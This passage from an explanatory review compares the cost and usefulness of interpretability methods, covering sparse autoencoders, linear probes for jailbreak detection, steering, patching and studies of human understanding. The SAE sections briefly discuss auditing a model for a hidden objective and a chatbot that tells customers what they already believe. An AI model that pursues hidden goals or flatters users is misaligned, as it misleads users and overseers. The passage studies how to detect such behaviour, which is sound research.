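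They also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe could use all 3,584 numbers, so it didn't depend on picking a few latents. It still did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than a probe trained on the original activations, so the SAEs must have discarded some information about harmful intent.

Marks, an interpretability researcher who discussed these results with the DeepMind team, accepts the data but disagrees about what they imply. He argues that a classifier restricted to a few concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, even if the SAE split every activation perfectly into understandable concepts. He therefore sees the experiments as a test of whether simple combinations of concepts generalise well, which has little to do with the quality of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues concede something similar about their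 own work.

The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why the probe did worse on the SAE's copies. A bank that wants to detect requests for help with fraud should still train a linear probe.

### Steering with SAE latents

SAEs can also change what a model writes. To steer a model towards a concept such as cake, a researcher adds the direction of a cake latent to the activations while the model generates text:

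$$x^{\text{steer}}=x+\alpha\,m\,v$$

Here v is the latent's direction, m is a typical scale for the latent, such as its highest observed value, and α sets the strength. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, measures how well this works. A language model gives each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an output rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a model that repeats "cake" endlessly gets no credit.

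Smith and colleagues list AxBench among the negative results for SAEs. Arad and colleagues (2025) later argued that SAE steering works well if the user chooses latents by their effect on the model's output. A latent can be active on texts about cake without making the model write about cake, so choosing latents by their descriptions can make SAEs look worse at steering than they are.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much an SAE's interpretability helps with steering in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a latent from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench's scoring.

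The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a random pair steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with hundreds of active latents per token. Interpretability scores therefore help only a little in choosing an SAE for steering.

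Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by about 53% on average compared with the selection method of Arad and colleagues. The method needs one extra forward pass per latent, so checking all 16,000 latents of one of their SAEs on a single text takes about 16,000 passes. That is very little computation compared with training a Gemma Scope SAE on eight billion tokens. In this case, choosing latents this way probably improved steering more than choosing a more interpretable SAE would have.

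After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. However, Wang and colleagues say this second comparison is between interpretability and the gain in steering score. SAEs that steer well from the start may have less room to improve, which could hide a link between interpretability and the final score. The 53% is also an improvement over another way of choosing latents, so it doesn't show whether steering with an SAE works better than asking for the concept in the prompt.

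### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Unlike a probe, which can find only the property in its labels, an SAE learns its latents without labels. Google DeepMind presents this as the main attraction of SAEs, because researchers can discover structure they did not predict.

SAE latents helped reveal flaws in the datasets in both sets of probing experiments. Smith and colleagues found from the latents that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Their linear probes might otherwise have learned the formatting instead of the intent. In Kantamneni and colleagues' dataset of human and AI text, the latent that separated the two was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space.

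Kantamneni and colleagues then found the punctuation problem without an SAE. They ran their ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation. This took extra computing, but far less than training an SAE.

They got a better result for SAEs on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent's classifications often differed from the labels, and many of the sentences where they differed turned out to be ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the dataset's labels. An ordinary probe also helped identify mislabelled sentences, but the single latent classified them considerably better. That makes sense, because the probe was trained on the faulty labels and the SAE was not.

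Descriptions of latents can be misleading, though. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A user who searched the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

SAEs also helped researchers audit a language model for a hidden objective. Marks, who worked on the audit, says that semantic search later proved a good alternative. It finds training texts by their meaning, much like the embedding similarity in the previous section. He concludes that understanding training data without interpretability methods is easier than he had thought. An auditor without access to the training data could not use semantic search.

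### Sharing the cost of a released suite

Lieberum and colleagues released the Gemma Scope weights for anyone to use, so the computing was done once and many users share the result. If 1,000 projects use the suite, each one's share of the computing is equivalent to collecting activations for about 3,000 of the probes in the earlier table. That is still a lot for a single classification task, but reasonable for a project that explores many parts of the model. Using the suite adds little computing, since finding the active latents among 131,072 takes about 5% as much arithmetic as running Gemma 2 9B on the same token. Users can also find descriptions of many latents on existing websites, which saves them further work.

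Shared SAEs help only people who study the same model. Google DeepMind had to train new SAEs for Gemma 3, much as the bank must retrain an amortised explainer whenever it replaces its credit model. A company with a private model must pay to train its own SAEs, or at least to adapt an existing suite if its model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. Smith and colleagues found that briefly training existing SAEs further on chat data worked about as well as training chat SAEs from scratch.

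### Should researchers always start with the simplest method?

After these results, Smith and colleagues decided to work less on improving SAEs. They had hoped that SAEs might reveal the true set of concepts inside a model, but they now doubt that such a set exists. They favour judging a method by whether it helps with a task people already care about, and comparing it with well-built simple alternatives. They argue that SAEs should already make something new possible if they are going to be useful for ambitious goals such as detecting deception. They still recommend SAEs for exploring strange behaviour and debugging datasets.

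In the discussion with Marks, a member of the team turned this into a rule for new projects. Researchers should always try strong simple methods first, and get excited about interpretability only if it helps with problems that those methods can't easily solve. A linear probe takes seconds to train, so trying one first wastes almost no time if it fails.

Marks's main objection concerns problems for which nobody can collect the right labels. For example, a chatbot might tell customers either what it believes is true or what they already believe. The two answers agree in most conversations, so a probe trained on those conversations can't learn to distinguish the motives. An SAE might have separate latents for the two motives, which a researcher could recognise by reading the latents' descriptions.

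Marks's evidence comes from a classifier that predicted people's jobs from short biographies and relied partly on gender. He and his colleagues used latents to remove the influence of gender without gender labels. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also did well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks says the result lowers his confidence that the method will work in harder cases, but he thinks the argument for it still holds.

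One reader asked whether the problem would arise in practice, since anyone willing to put that much work into interpretability could collect better data instead. Nobody in the exchange gave an example that settles this. The DeepMind team member who recommended simple methods also warned that they may stop being good enough as models change, and sees this as a reason to continue interpretability research.

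A linear probe also explains very little. It can indicate that a message probably involves fraud, but not which parts of the model's computation led to the answer. Marks doesn't count a probe as an interpretability method if people use it only as a classifier. To learn how the model produced an output, researchers have to change its internals and see how the output changes.

### Exact and approximate patching

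The standard experiment of this kind is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and saves the activations. She then runs the first prompt again, but replaces one component's output with its output from the second prompt. If the model now gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark.

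Testing each component takes one more run. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), so testing every head takes 144 runs. Testing each head separately at ten token positions takes 1,440.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient. If m is the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris", and a component's activation is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, the estimated effect is

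$$\Delta m \approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so the researcher needs two forward passes and one backward pass whether she tests 144 components or a million.

Attribution patching gives an exact estimate only if the output changes in a straight line. Where the slope is zero, it can miss a real effect, as the plain gradient did for the applicant with six missed payments. Integrated gradients can fix the problem here too, but it needs more passes through the model.

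### When an attribution graph saves time

An attribution graph extends the approximation to SAE latents. For each active latent in one layer, it records how a small change in that latent would affect every latent in the next layer. Researchers can use the graph to predict the effect of switching a latent off. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) used Pythia-70M, a small open language model, to measure whether this is faster than rerunning the layer with the latent switched off.

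These SAEs keep the 16 latents with the highest scores and set the other 32,752 to zero. This cutoff causes large errors in the standard graph's predictions. Suppose an SAE keeps two latents, and the highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. If switching off a latent in an earlier layer raises the third score to 3.2, the third latent goes from 0 to 3.2 and the second drops from 3 to 0. The standard graph predicts no change in either, because it treats the set of active latents as fixed. In the five public pairs of SAEs with such a cutoff, switching off one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases.

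Li's alternative, the margin graph, applies the cutoff again after predicting the new scores. The table shows the total time in milliseconds, including the time to build the graph, for different numbers of changes at one token position. The A100 is a graphics processor for data centres, and the M4 is a processor found in laptops.

| Processor | Changes tested | Standard graph | Margin graph | Exact |
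|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M4 | 16 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 23.3 |
| Apple M4 | 48 | 24.1 | 33.1 | 29.1 |
| Apple M4 | 192 | 24.4 | 41.1 | 58.3 |
| Apple M4 | 768 | 26.1 | 76.9 | 165.1 |
| Nvidia A100 | 16 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 2.8 |
| Nvidia A100 | 48 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| Nvidia A100 | 192 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Nvidia A100 | 768 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 6.5 |

On the M4, the standard graph was faster than exact recomputation with 48 or more changes for this pair of SAEs, and with 96 or more for a pair that Li trained. On the A100, it was never faster, even with 768 changes. If the exact method's time kept rising at the same rate, the two would take equally long at about 1,500 changes. That many would rarely be useful, since Li's main tests used 48 per position. Those tests set each of the 16 active latents to three different strengths.

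The approximation was also inaccurate. Across those 48 changes, the standard graph's median error was 56% of the size of the true change, compared with 3% for the margin graph. A version that used integrated gradients and reapplied the cutoff was almost exact, but slower than exact recomputation at every count and on both processors.

These timings come from one layer of a very small model, which a graphics processor can run hundreds of times in parallel. In a large model, each exact run would take much longer, but so would building the graph, because it needs a separate derivative for every active latent. Attribution patching avoids computing these separate derivatives only because it tracks a single output. A graph saves time when each derivative can be reused for many changes, for example when a researcher tries many strengths and combinations of the same latents.

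Li also tested whether more accurate predictions of the latents lead to more accurate predictions of what the model writes. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and each method predicted how far changing one latent would shift the model's preference for the correct verb. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, about twice the standard graph's 0.146 and worse than the 0.237 from predicting no shift. Even using the exact values of the latents gave an error of 0.269. The SAE's copy leaves out part of each activation. The test held that part fixed, although it changes in the real model, so better estimates of the latents couldn't make up for the omission.

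## Do people understand a model better when its explanation is more accurate?

People predict a model's behavior better with a fully correct explanation than with one that is 30% wrong. We don't yet know whether smaller improvements help, and many people learn little even from a perfect explanation. Studies of real explainers have found almost no link between fidelity scores and understanding, but the methods they compared also differ in how easy they are to read.

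### An experiment with planted errors

Baer and colleagues controlled the accuracy of an explanation by simulating both the data and the classifier. They generated curves of 200 points that moved up and down at random, then added a peak or a valley 30 points wide at a random place in each one. The curve belonged to Class A if they had added a peak and Class B if they had added a valley. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants couldn't tell from the curve alone which one had been added. A heatmap marked the added section but not the class, so participants still had to work out the rule.

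The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heatmaps of only one quality. For about a quarter of them, the heatmap was centred exactly on the added peak or valley. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped with the correct stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. A shift of four or five points reduced the overlap to 85%. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Participants made 20 practice predictions, with the classifier's answer shown after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The table shows the test results, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

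| Heatmap correct | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

An ordinary significance test can detect a difference, but failing to detect one doesn't prove that there is none. Baer and colleagues therefore tested each comparison twice, once to see whether accuracy fell at all and once to see whether they could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points (two extra mistakes in 20 predictions) or more. If they found no fall and could rule out a large one, they concluded there was no meaningful loss. If they could neither detect a fall nor rule out a large one, the comparison was inconclusive.

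| Comparison | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 | −1.7 to 14.8 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | 14.6 | 7.0 to 22.2 | Meaningful loss |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 | 9.0 to 24.0 | Meaningful loss |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 | 1.9 to 14.2 | Meaningful loss |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 | −3.2 to 7.0 | No meaningful loss |

The last 15 points of correctness may still matter, despite the result in the first row. The best estimate is a loss of 6.6 points without them, but the true loss could be zero or twice that. The study had 51 people per group, and it would have needed about 125 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 6.6 points.

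Baer and colleagues think the results point to a threshold between 70% and 100% correctness, below which explanations stop helping. But they note that the first two steps down had similar estimated losses, 6.6 and 8.1 points. A steady decline that stops once people are guessing would produce similar figures. At 70% correctness, participants were only 4.4 points above chance, so their accuracy could hardly fall by another 10 points unless the heatmaps made them do worse than guessing. The last row therefore mostly reflects how little room accuracy had to fall. In an easier task, a 70% heatmap might still be clearly better than a 55% one.

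### Why perfect heatmaps left many people guessing

The 69% average for perfect heatmaps combines two different groups. Of the 51 participants, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others stayed near chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. So less accurate heatmaps reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the classifier, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

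Some people could predict the classifier's output without being able to say how it worked. Among the 23 who did well with perfect heatmaps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without grasping the rule, or they may have found an abstract curve hard to put into words. Across all four groups, another 23 participants described only the heatmap, not the curve underneath, which suggests that the format confused some of them.

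Asking users whether they understand wouldn't reveal the problem. With perfect heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With heatmaps that were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although their group predicted little better than chance. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier. They were right 52% of the time (chance was 50%), and were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

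Baer and colleagues gave every group a heatmap, so their results can't show whether a 70% heatmap is useless or worse than no heatmap. They also tested only one kind of error, a sideways shift. Errors scattered over the whole input might affect people differently.

### Studies of real explainers

Before this experiment, researchers mostly looked for a link by comparing existing explainers. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, had 320 lay participants judge whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. The researchers compared people's accuracy on each picture with how well the heatmap matched a box other people drew around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM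 on ordinary photographs, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for a second explainer on both sets of pictures.

These scores measure whether a heatmap marks the object, not whether it marks what the classifier used, so they are weak evidence about fidelity. A more informative result from the study comes from a group that saw heatmaps made by a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture and has no access to the classifier. On a mix of ordinary photographs and photographs altered to fool the classifier, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM and 73.9% for the other explainer. The differences were not statistically significant. Heatmaps with no information about the classifier were therefore about as helpful as real ones, presumably because people could recognise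 the objects themselves.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to that of Baer and colleagues, with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, participants saw a classifier's answers for five pictures, along with heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. The new pictures had no heatmaps, because a heatmap can give away the answer without helping anyone understand the model.

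They divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had trained without heatmaps and combined the three rounds into one score, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped. The first task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. In its last round, people trained with Grad-CAM were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% without heatmaps. The other tasks were to learn how one classifier separates two families of leaves, and to predict when another would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. The table also shows how many passes each explainer needs at the common settings described earlier, which may differ from those in the study. Asterisks mark statistically significant improvements.

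| Explainer | Forward and backward passes | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Under 2 | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradient | 2 | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 40 | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 100 | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | Hundreds | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | – | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

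Explanations that took more compute didn't reliably help people understand the model better. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which need the least compute, each came first or joint first on one task. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly on two tasks, and no method helped on the fox task.

Colin and colleagues also measured fidelity with a deletion test. Fidelity had a weak and possibly negative correlation with usefulness, and the least useful explainers on the first two tasks were among the most faithful. But each task had only six explainers, so this correlation is very imprecise.

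They then looked for other reasons why heatmaps fail. They estimated each heatmap's complexity from how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler heatmaps were more useful on huskies and wolves, but the result on leaves was inconclusive. Heatmaps seem to fail on the foxes for a different reason. A heatmap can show that the classifier relied on the ears, but not whether it responded to pointed or rounded ones. Heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), concludes that attribution methods can reveal biases in simple cases but are of little use in complex ones. Fel went on to develop methods that identify which visual concepts a model uses. If he is right, running the same attribution method for longer won't help with the foxes, because even its exact answer lacks the information people need.

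*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith et al., 2025) tested Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backprop on 166 graduates in information and communication technology. One task was to estimate how accurate an image classifier was. Grad-CAM helped people most, while Guided Backprop scored best on mathematical measures, including fidelity. Some of these measures correlated with people's performance, but often in a counterintuitive way. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the three methods.

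The fidelity measures may be flawed, so these results may not show that more faithful explanations fail to help people. As described earlier, Guided Backprop produces nearly the same outlines for a network with random weights, so it is doubtful that its explanations were the most faithful. The comparison with LIME is more relevant to whether extra computing is worthwhile, because LIME needs far more of it than Grad-CAM but helped people less.

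### Accuracy, appearance and complexity

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of fidelity, because the explainers' outputs also look different. Grad-CAM produces smooth coloured areas, LIME highlights separate pieces of the picture, and Guided Backprop mostly shows edges. Suppose one explainer's higher fidelity raises people's accuracy by 10 points, but its cluttered heatmaps lower it by 15. A comparison with a simpler explainer would show a loss of five points, even though the higher fidelity helped. Baer and colleagues add that the explainers in such studies often had similar fidelity scores, which makes any effect on people hard to detect.

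Imperfect fidelity scores also make a real link between fidelity and understanding look weaker. Suppose true fidelity has a correlation of 0.6 with understanding, and the score has a correlation of 0.5 with true fidelity. If the errors in the score are unrelated to understanding, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The score's correlation with true fidelity may be even lower than 0.5, given how often fidelity tests disagree.

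The weak correlations are therefore compatible with the results of Baer and colleagues. They show that a fidelity score is a poor guide for choosing between explainers whose output looks different, but not that accuracy is useless to people. The kind of explanation may matter more than its accuracy. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, found that other types of explanation usually helped people more than heatmaps did.

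### How readers use the numbers

Small improvements in accuracy may also not help because people don't read attributions closely. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's output from five features, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. Sometimes the students also saw a chart of signed attributions, with bars pointing towards one answer or the other. Everyone who used this chart roughly added up the bars on each side. They often looked only at the longest bars, and considered the short ones when the two sides were nearly equal. One student just counted which colour appeared more often.

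The researchers then collected predictions from 335 people online and worked out which strategy best matched each person's answers. About 14% seemed to be guessing. Of the rest, everyone who could see the signed chart matched the adding strategy. When the chart showed only each feature's importance, not its direction, people used several strategies, and some ignored the explanation. Showing the signs takes no extra computing, because the explainer has already computed them, and it seems to help people use the chart more consistently.

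In the Wells Fargo example, the two longest bars account for 2.94 of the 3.24 log-odds to be explained, or 91%. If the longest bar is 10 centimetres on the page, a standard error of 0.02 is about one millimetre. Reducing the error to 0.002 would take 100 times as many model calls and correct the bar by less than a millimetre, which a reader adding up the longest bars wouldn't notice.

Small errors can matter when the bars for and against approval nearly balance. If the bars for approval add up to 1.00 and those against add up to 0.98, an error of 0.03 can change which side looks stronger. This rarely causes trouble, because a bank already knows what its model decided and doesn't have to infer it from the chart.

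Adding up the bars in a chart of Shapley values also takes only a shallow understanding of the model. The values are guaranteed to sum to the gap between the model's output and a baseline, so a reader can often predict the output by addition without learning anything that would help with the next applicant. Bin Rawshan and colleagues therefore also tested people without the charts. People who had trained with explanations generally did better than people who had never seen any, so they had learned something about the model.

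Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built simulated readers that used these strategies and gave them attributions from different explainers. The simulated readers did worst with plain gradients and about equally well with SHAP and LIME, though slightly worse with LIME when the chart was signed. The researchers offer these results only as hypotheses to test on people.

### What more computing can do for a reader

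If people's accuracy rises in a straight line between 70% and 100% correctness, the figures from Baer and colleagues imply that each extra point of correctness adds about half a point to people's accuracy. Improving a heatmap from 97% to 99% correctness would then give about one more correct prediction in 100, while improving it from 70% to 100% would give about 15 more. Extra computing is therefore most valuable when it turns a mediocre explanation into a nearly correct one.

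Nobody knows where LIME or KernelSHAP would fall on this scale, because the percentages measure overlap with a planted answer. A more practical check is to compute a few explanations with and without the extra model calls and see whether a reader would notice a difference, such as in the order of the longest bars or the position of the brightest area. If not, the extra calls are very unlikely to improve anyone's understanding.

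Software uses every decimal of an explanation, and it can need either more or less accuracy per explanation than a human reader does, depending on the kind of error. Suppose an auditor's program averages one feature's attribution over a million decisions. Independent random errors of 0.02 shrink to about 0.00002 in the average, so rough estimates are good enough. But a consistent bias of 0.02 stays at 0.02 and could produce a false finding, even though it would be too small to see on a single chart.

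The results may not apply to experts either. Most of the participants were lay people with a few minutes of practice, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. An engineer debugging a credit model might spend an hour on one prediction and investigate even a feature with a small score, so a correction that an applicant would never notice could keep her from investigating the wrong feature. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 machine learning researchers, who were right 76.7% of the time with similar training images and 68.0% with Grad-CAM. But this compares two kinds of explanation rather than two levels of accuracy, and only five or six researchers saw each kind. Baer and colleagues suggest that expertise could either reduce or amplify the effect of an inaccurate explanation, but none of these studies tested experts with explanations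 of controlled accuracy.

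## Do longer or more detailed explanations lead to better decisions?

Longer explanations take more time to read, and there is little evidence that the extra time leads to better decisions. When people already have an AI's advice, adding an explanation of any kind improves their accuracy only slightly on average. Explanations help most when they make the AI's answer easier to check, but extra length can make checking harder.

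The reader's time can also cost far more than the computing. Suppose loan officers read an explanation for each of the bank's million decisions, and a more detailed version takes ten seconds longer to read. That adds about 2,800 hours of reading, which costs about $83,000 at $30 an hour. At the earlier rates, computing the explanations with KernelSHAP and one background row takes 580 hours of machine time, which costs $580 at $1 an hour.

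### How much time extra detail takes

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured which kinds of detail slow readers down. The explanations were lists of rules that the researchers wrote by hand. For the bank, such a rule might be "decline if utilisation is high and there are many inquiries". The study's rules described which foods or medicines suited invented aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to work out whether a recommendation would still be right or wrong after one input changed.

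The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts and how often the same conditions appeared. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, sometimes with its own name. For example, the bank might define "credit strain" as high utilisation plus many inquiries and then use that term in other rules. The table shows the added response time for correct answers, which is the estimated effect of each step multiplied by the range tested.

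| Change | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 lines to 10 | 8 seconds | 9 seconds |
| From 2 items per outcome to 5 | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| From 1 new concept to 5 | 24 seconds | 24 seconds |
| From 2 appearances of each condition to 5 | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |

New concepts clearly took the most time, and the effect of repetition was not statistically significant. But the comparison is slightly biased against new concepts, because participants had to work through every concept to find the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply.

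Participants took 8 seconds longer with recipes and 13 seconds longer with medicines when the rules gave a concept a name than when they spelled out its conditions each time. Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time, and they suggest that the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan. If the same holds for other formats, an explanation built from unfamiliar concepts, such as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, could be slow to read even when it is short.

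None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The number of items per outcome came closest. The estimate for medicines implies that if people were right 90% of the time with two items, they would be right about 86% of the time with five. The type of question had a much larger effect. By the same calculation, accuracy would fall from 90% to 69% if people were asked how a changed input would affect the answer instead of being asked for a simple prediction.

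Two features of the experiments probably hid some effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could make up for a harder explanation by taking longer. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people they recruited. A hurried loan officer, or an applicant who struggles with rules, might make more mistakes instead of slowing down.

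### What people prefer and what helps them

Participants in these experiments rated explanations as harder to use when they were longer or had more concepts. But the participants were crowd workers, who earned more per hour if they finished sooner. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, noted that people seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple lines that each defined a concept.

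Other studies have found that people like more detail. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations from a system that detects events such as illegal fishing by chaining together many logical steps. The researchers wrote rules that remove one type of information at a time from the explanations, then asked 123 crowd workers and five industry experts to rate the results. Participants generally preferred the more complex versions, but only after the researchers had removed the lowest-level logical steps. Participants gave lower ratings to versions that included common knowledge or unnecessary background.

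Their review of earlier work shows why such ratings are a poor guide to usefulness. In one set of studies, people rated explanations higher when they listed more causes, apparently because a longer list makes the outcome seem inevitable. In another, people preferred more detail even when the details were unrelated to the cause. A long explanation of a wrong prediction could satisfy people for the same reasons.

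The closest evidence to the bank's case is *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021). People chose between explanations of loan decisions and of targeted adverts, each with either three or six features. They were willing to accept the moderate complexity of six. For loans, they preferred specific features to broad categories. They generally disliked counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the decision, but disliked them less after a denial. A notice with four specific reasons therefore seems acceptable to applicants, but the study didn't test whether applicants could use the reasons to improve their chances.

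Detail can also increase trust without improving judgement. Lage and colleagues describe a study of clinical decision support in which overly detailed explanations raised trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but lowered trust.

### Does the format matter?

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) studied Bayesian optimisation, a method that looks for good settings by trying some and learning from the results. In the study, 213 people adjusted a simulated egg cooker to make a perfect soft-boiled egg. They started from the optimiser's recommended settings, which were slightly wrong, and had five attempts per egg. They cooked three eggs without an explanation, then three with an explanation, which was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text.

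Participants cooked 344 of 639 eggs perfectly (54%) with explanations and 185 of 639 (29%) without them. They also reported less mental effort with an explanation, even though they had more to read. The three formats did not differ significantly in success rate or number of attempts.

The improvement with explanations is weaker evidence than it looks. The block without explanations always came first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The explanations also indicated which settings to adjust, and the rules and the text gave a range for each one. For an ostrich egg, the text recommended a yolk temperature between 61 and 62 degrees, and the correct value was 62. A loan officer who sees Shapley values gets nothing that close to the answer. Practice doesn't affect the comparison between formats, because different people saw each one, but finding no significant differences among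 groups of 71 doesn't prove that the formats are equally good.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people models that predicted house prices from either two or eight features. According to Lage and colleagues' summary of an early version, people found it harder to predict a model's output when the explanation was longer or when they couldn't see how the model worked, even after many examples. Longer explanations may have made prediction harder partly because a model with eight features is itself more complicated. An explanation that covered only two of the eight features would be easier to follow, but it would leave out information the model uses.

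Lage and colleagues also mention a small study of recommender systems in which complete explanations were important for understanding how the system worked. Someone who wants to learn how a model behaves may therefore need more detail than someone making a single decision.

### The most an explanation could add

A disappointing result in a user study can mean that the explanation was bad or that the task left no room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate the two by calculating how well an ideal user would do. This user knows exactly how the available information relates to the outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The value of the information about each case is

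$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid x\bigr]\Bigr] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\bigr]$$

Here x is the set of features, a is the action, s is the true state of the world, and u is the payoff. The first term is the ideal user's average payoff when she sees each case. The second is the best average payoff from taking the same action every time.

Suppose 80% of the bank's applicants would repay, and a loan officer scores 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Approving everyone scores 0.80 on average. If an ideal user of the application files would average 0.88, the files can raise the average score by at most 0.08.

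The formula doesn't include the explanation. An explainer computes its output from the features and the prediction, so an ideal user who already has both learns nothing new from it. In this example, no explainer can raise the officer's average above 0.88, however much computing it uses. Real officers do worse because they miss patterns in the files, and an explanation can help only by drawing their attention to those patterns. This assumes that the officer sees everything the model sees, and if she doesn't, the explanation may tell her something new.

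Guo and colleagues then measure how much of the value people already capture without the explanation. Suppose an ideal user who saw only the officers' decisions would score 0.84, leaving 0.04 to gain. An explanation that raises the officers' own average from 0.83 to 0.84 has a behavioural value of 0.01, a quarter of the remaining 0.04.

They applied the measure to two earlier experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The table shows how much each explanation raised people's accuracy.

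| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap from LIME | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Heatmap of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Highlighting random words takes no model calls, yet it produced most of the gain that LIME did. The intervals overlap, so LIME may not have been better at all. The random heatmap gives no information about the review, so its effect must come from how people behaved. They may have read more carefully, or they may have been more willing to accept an AI's answer when it came with something that looked like a reason. Accepting the AI's answer would help on this task, because people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026). On a task where people do better than the AI, accepting its answers more readily would lower their accuracy.

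In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01 across two sets of reviews and four types of explanation. Explanations written by human experts, probably the most expensive kind per review, changed accuracy by 0.00 on both sets. The measure would have predicted this, since nearly all the explanations contained almost no information that people weren't already using.

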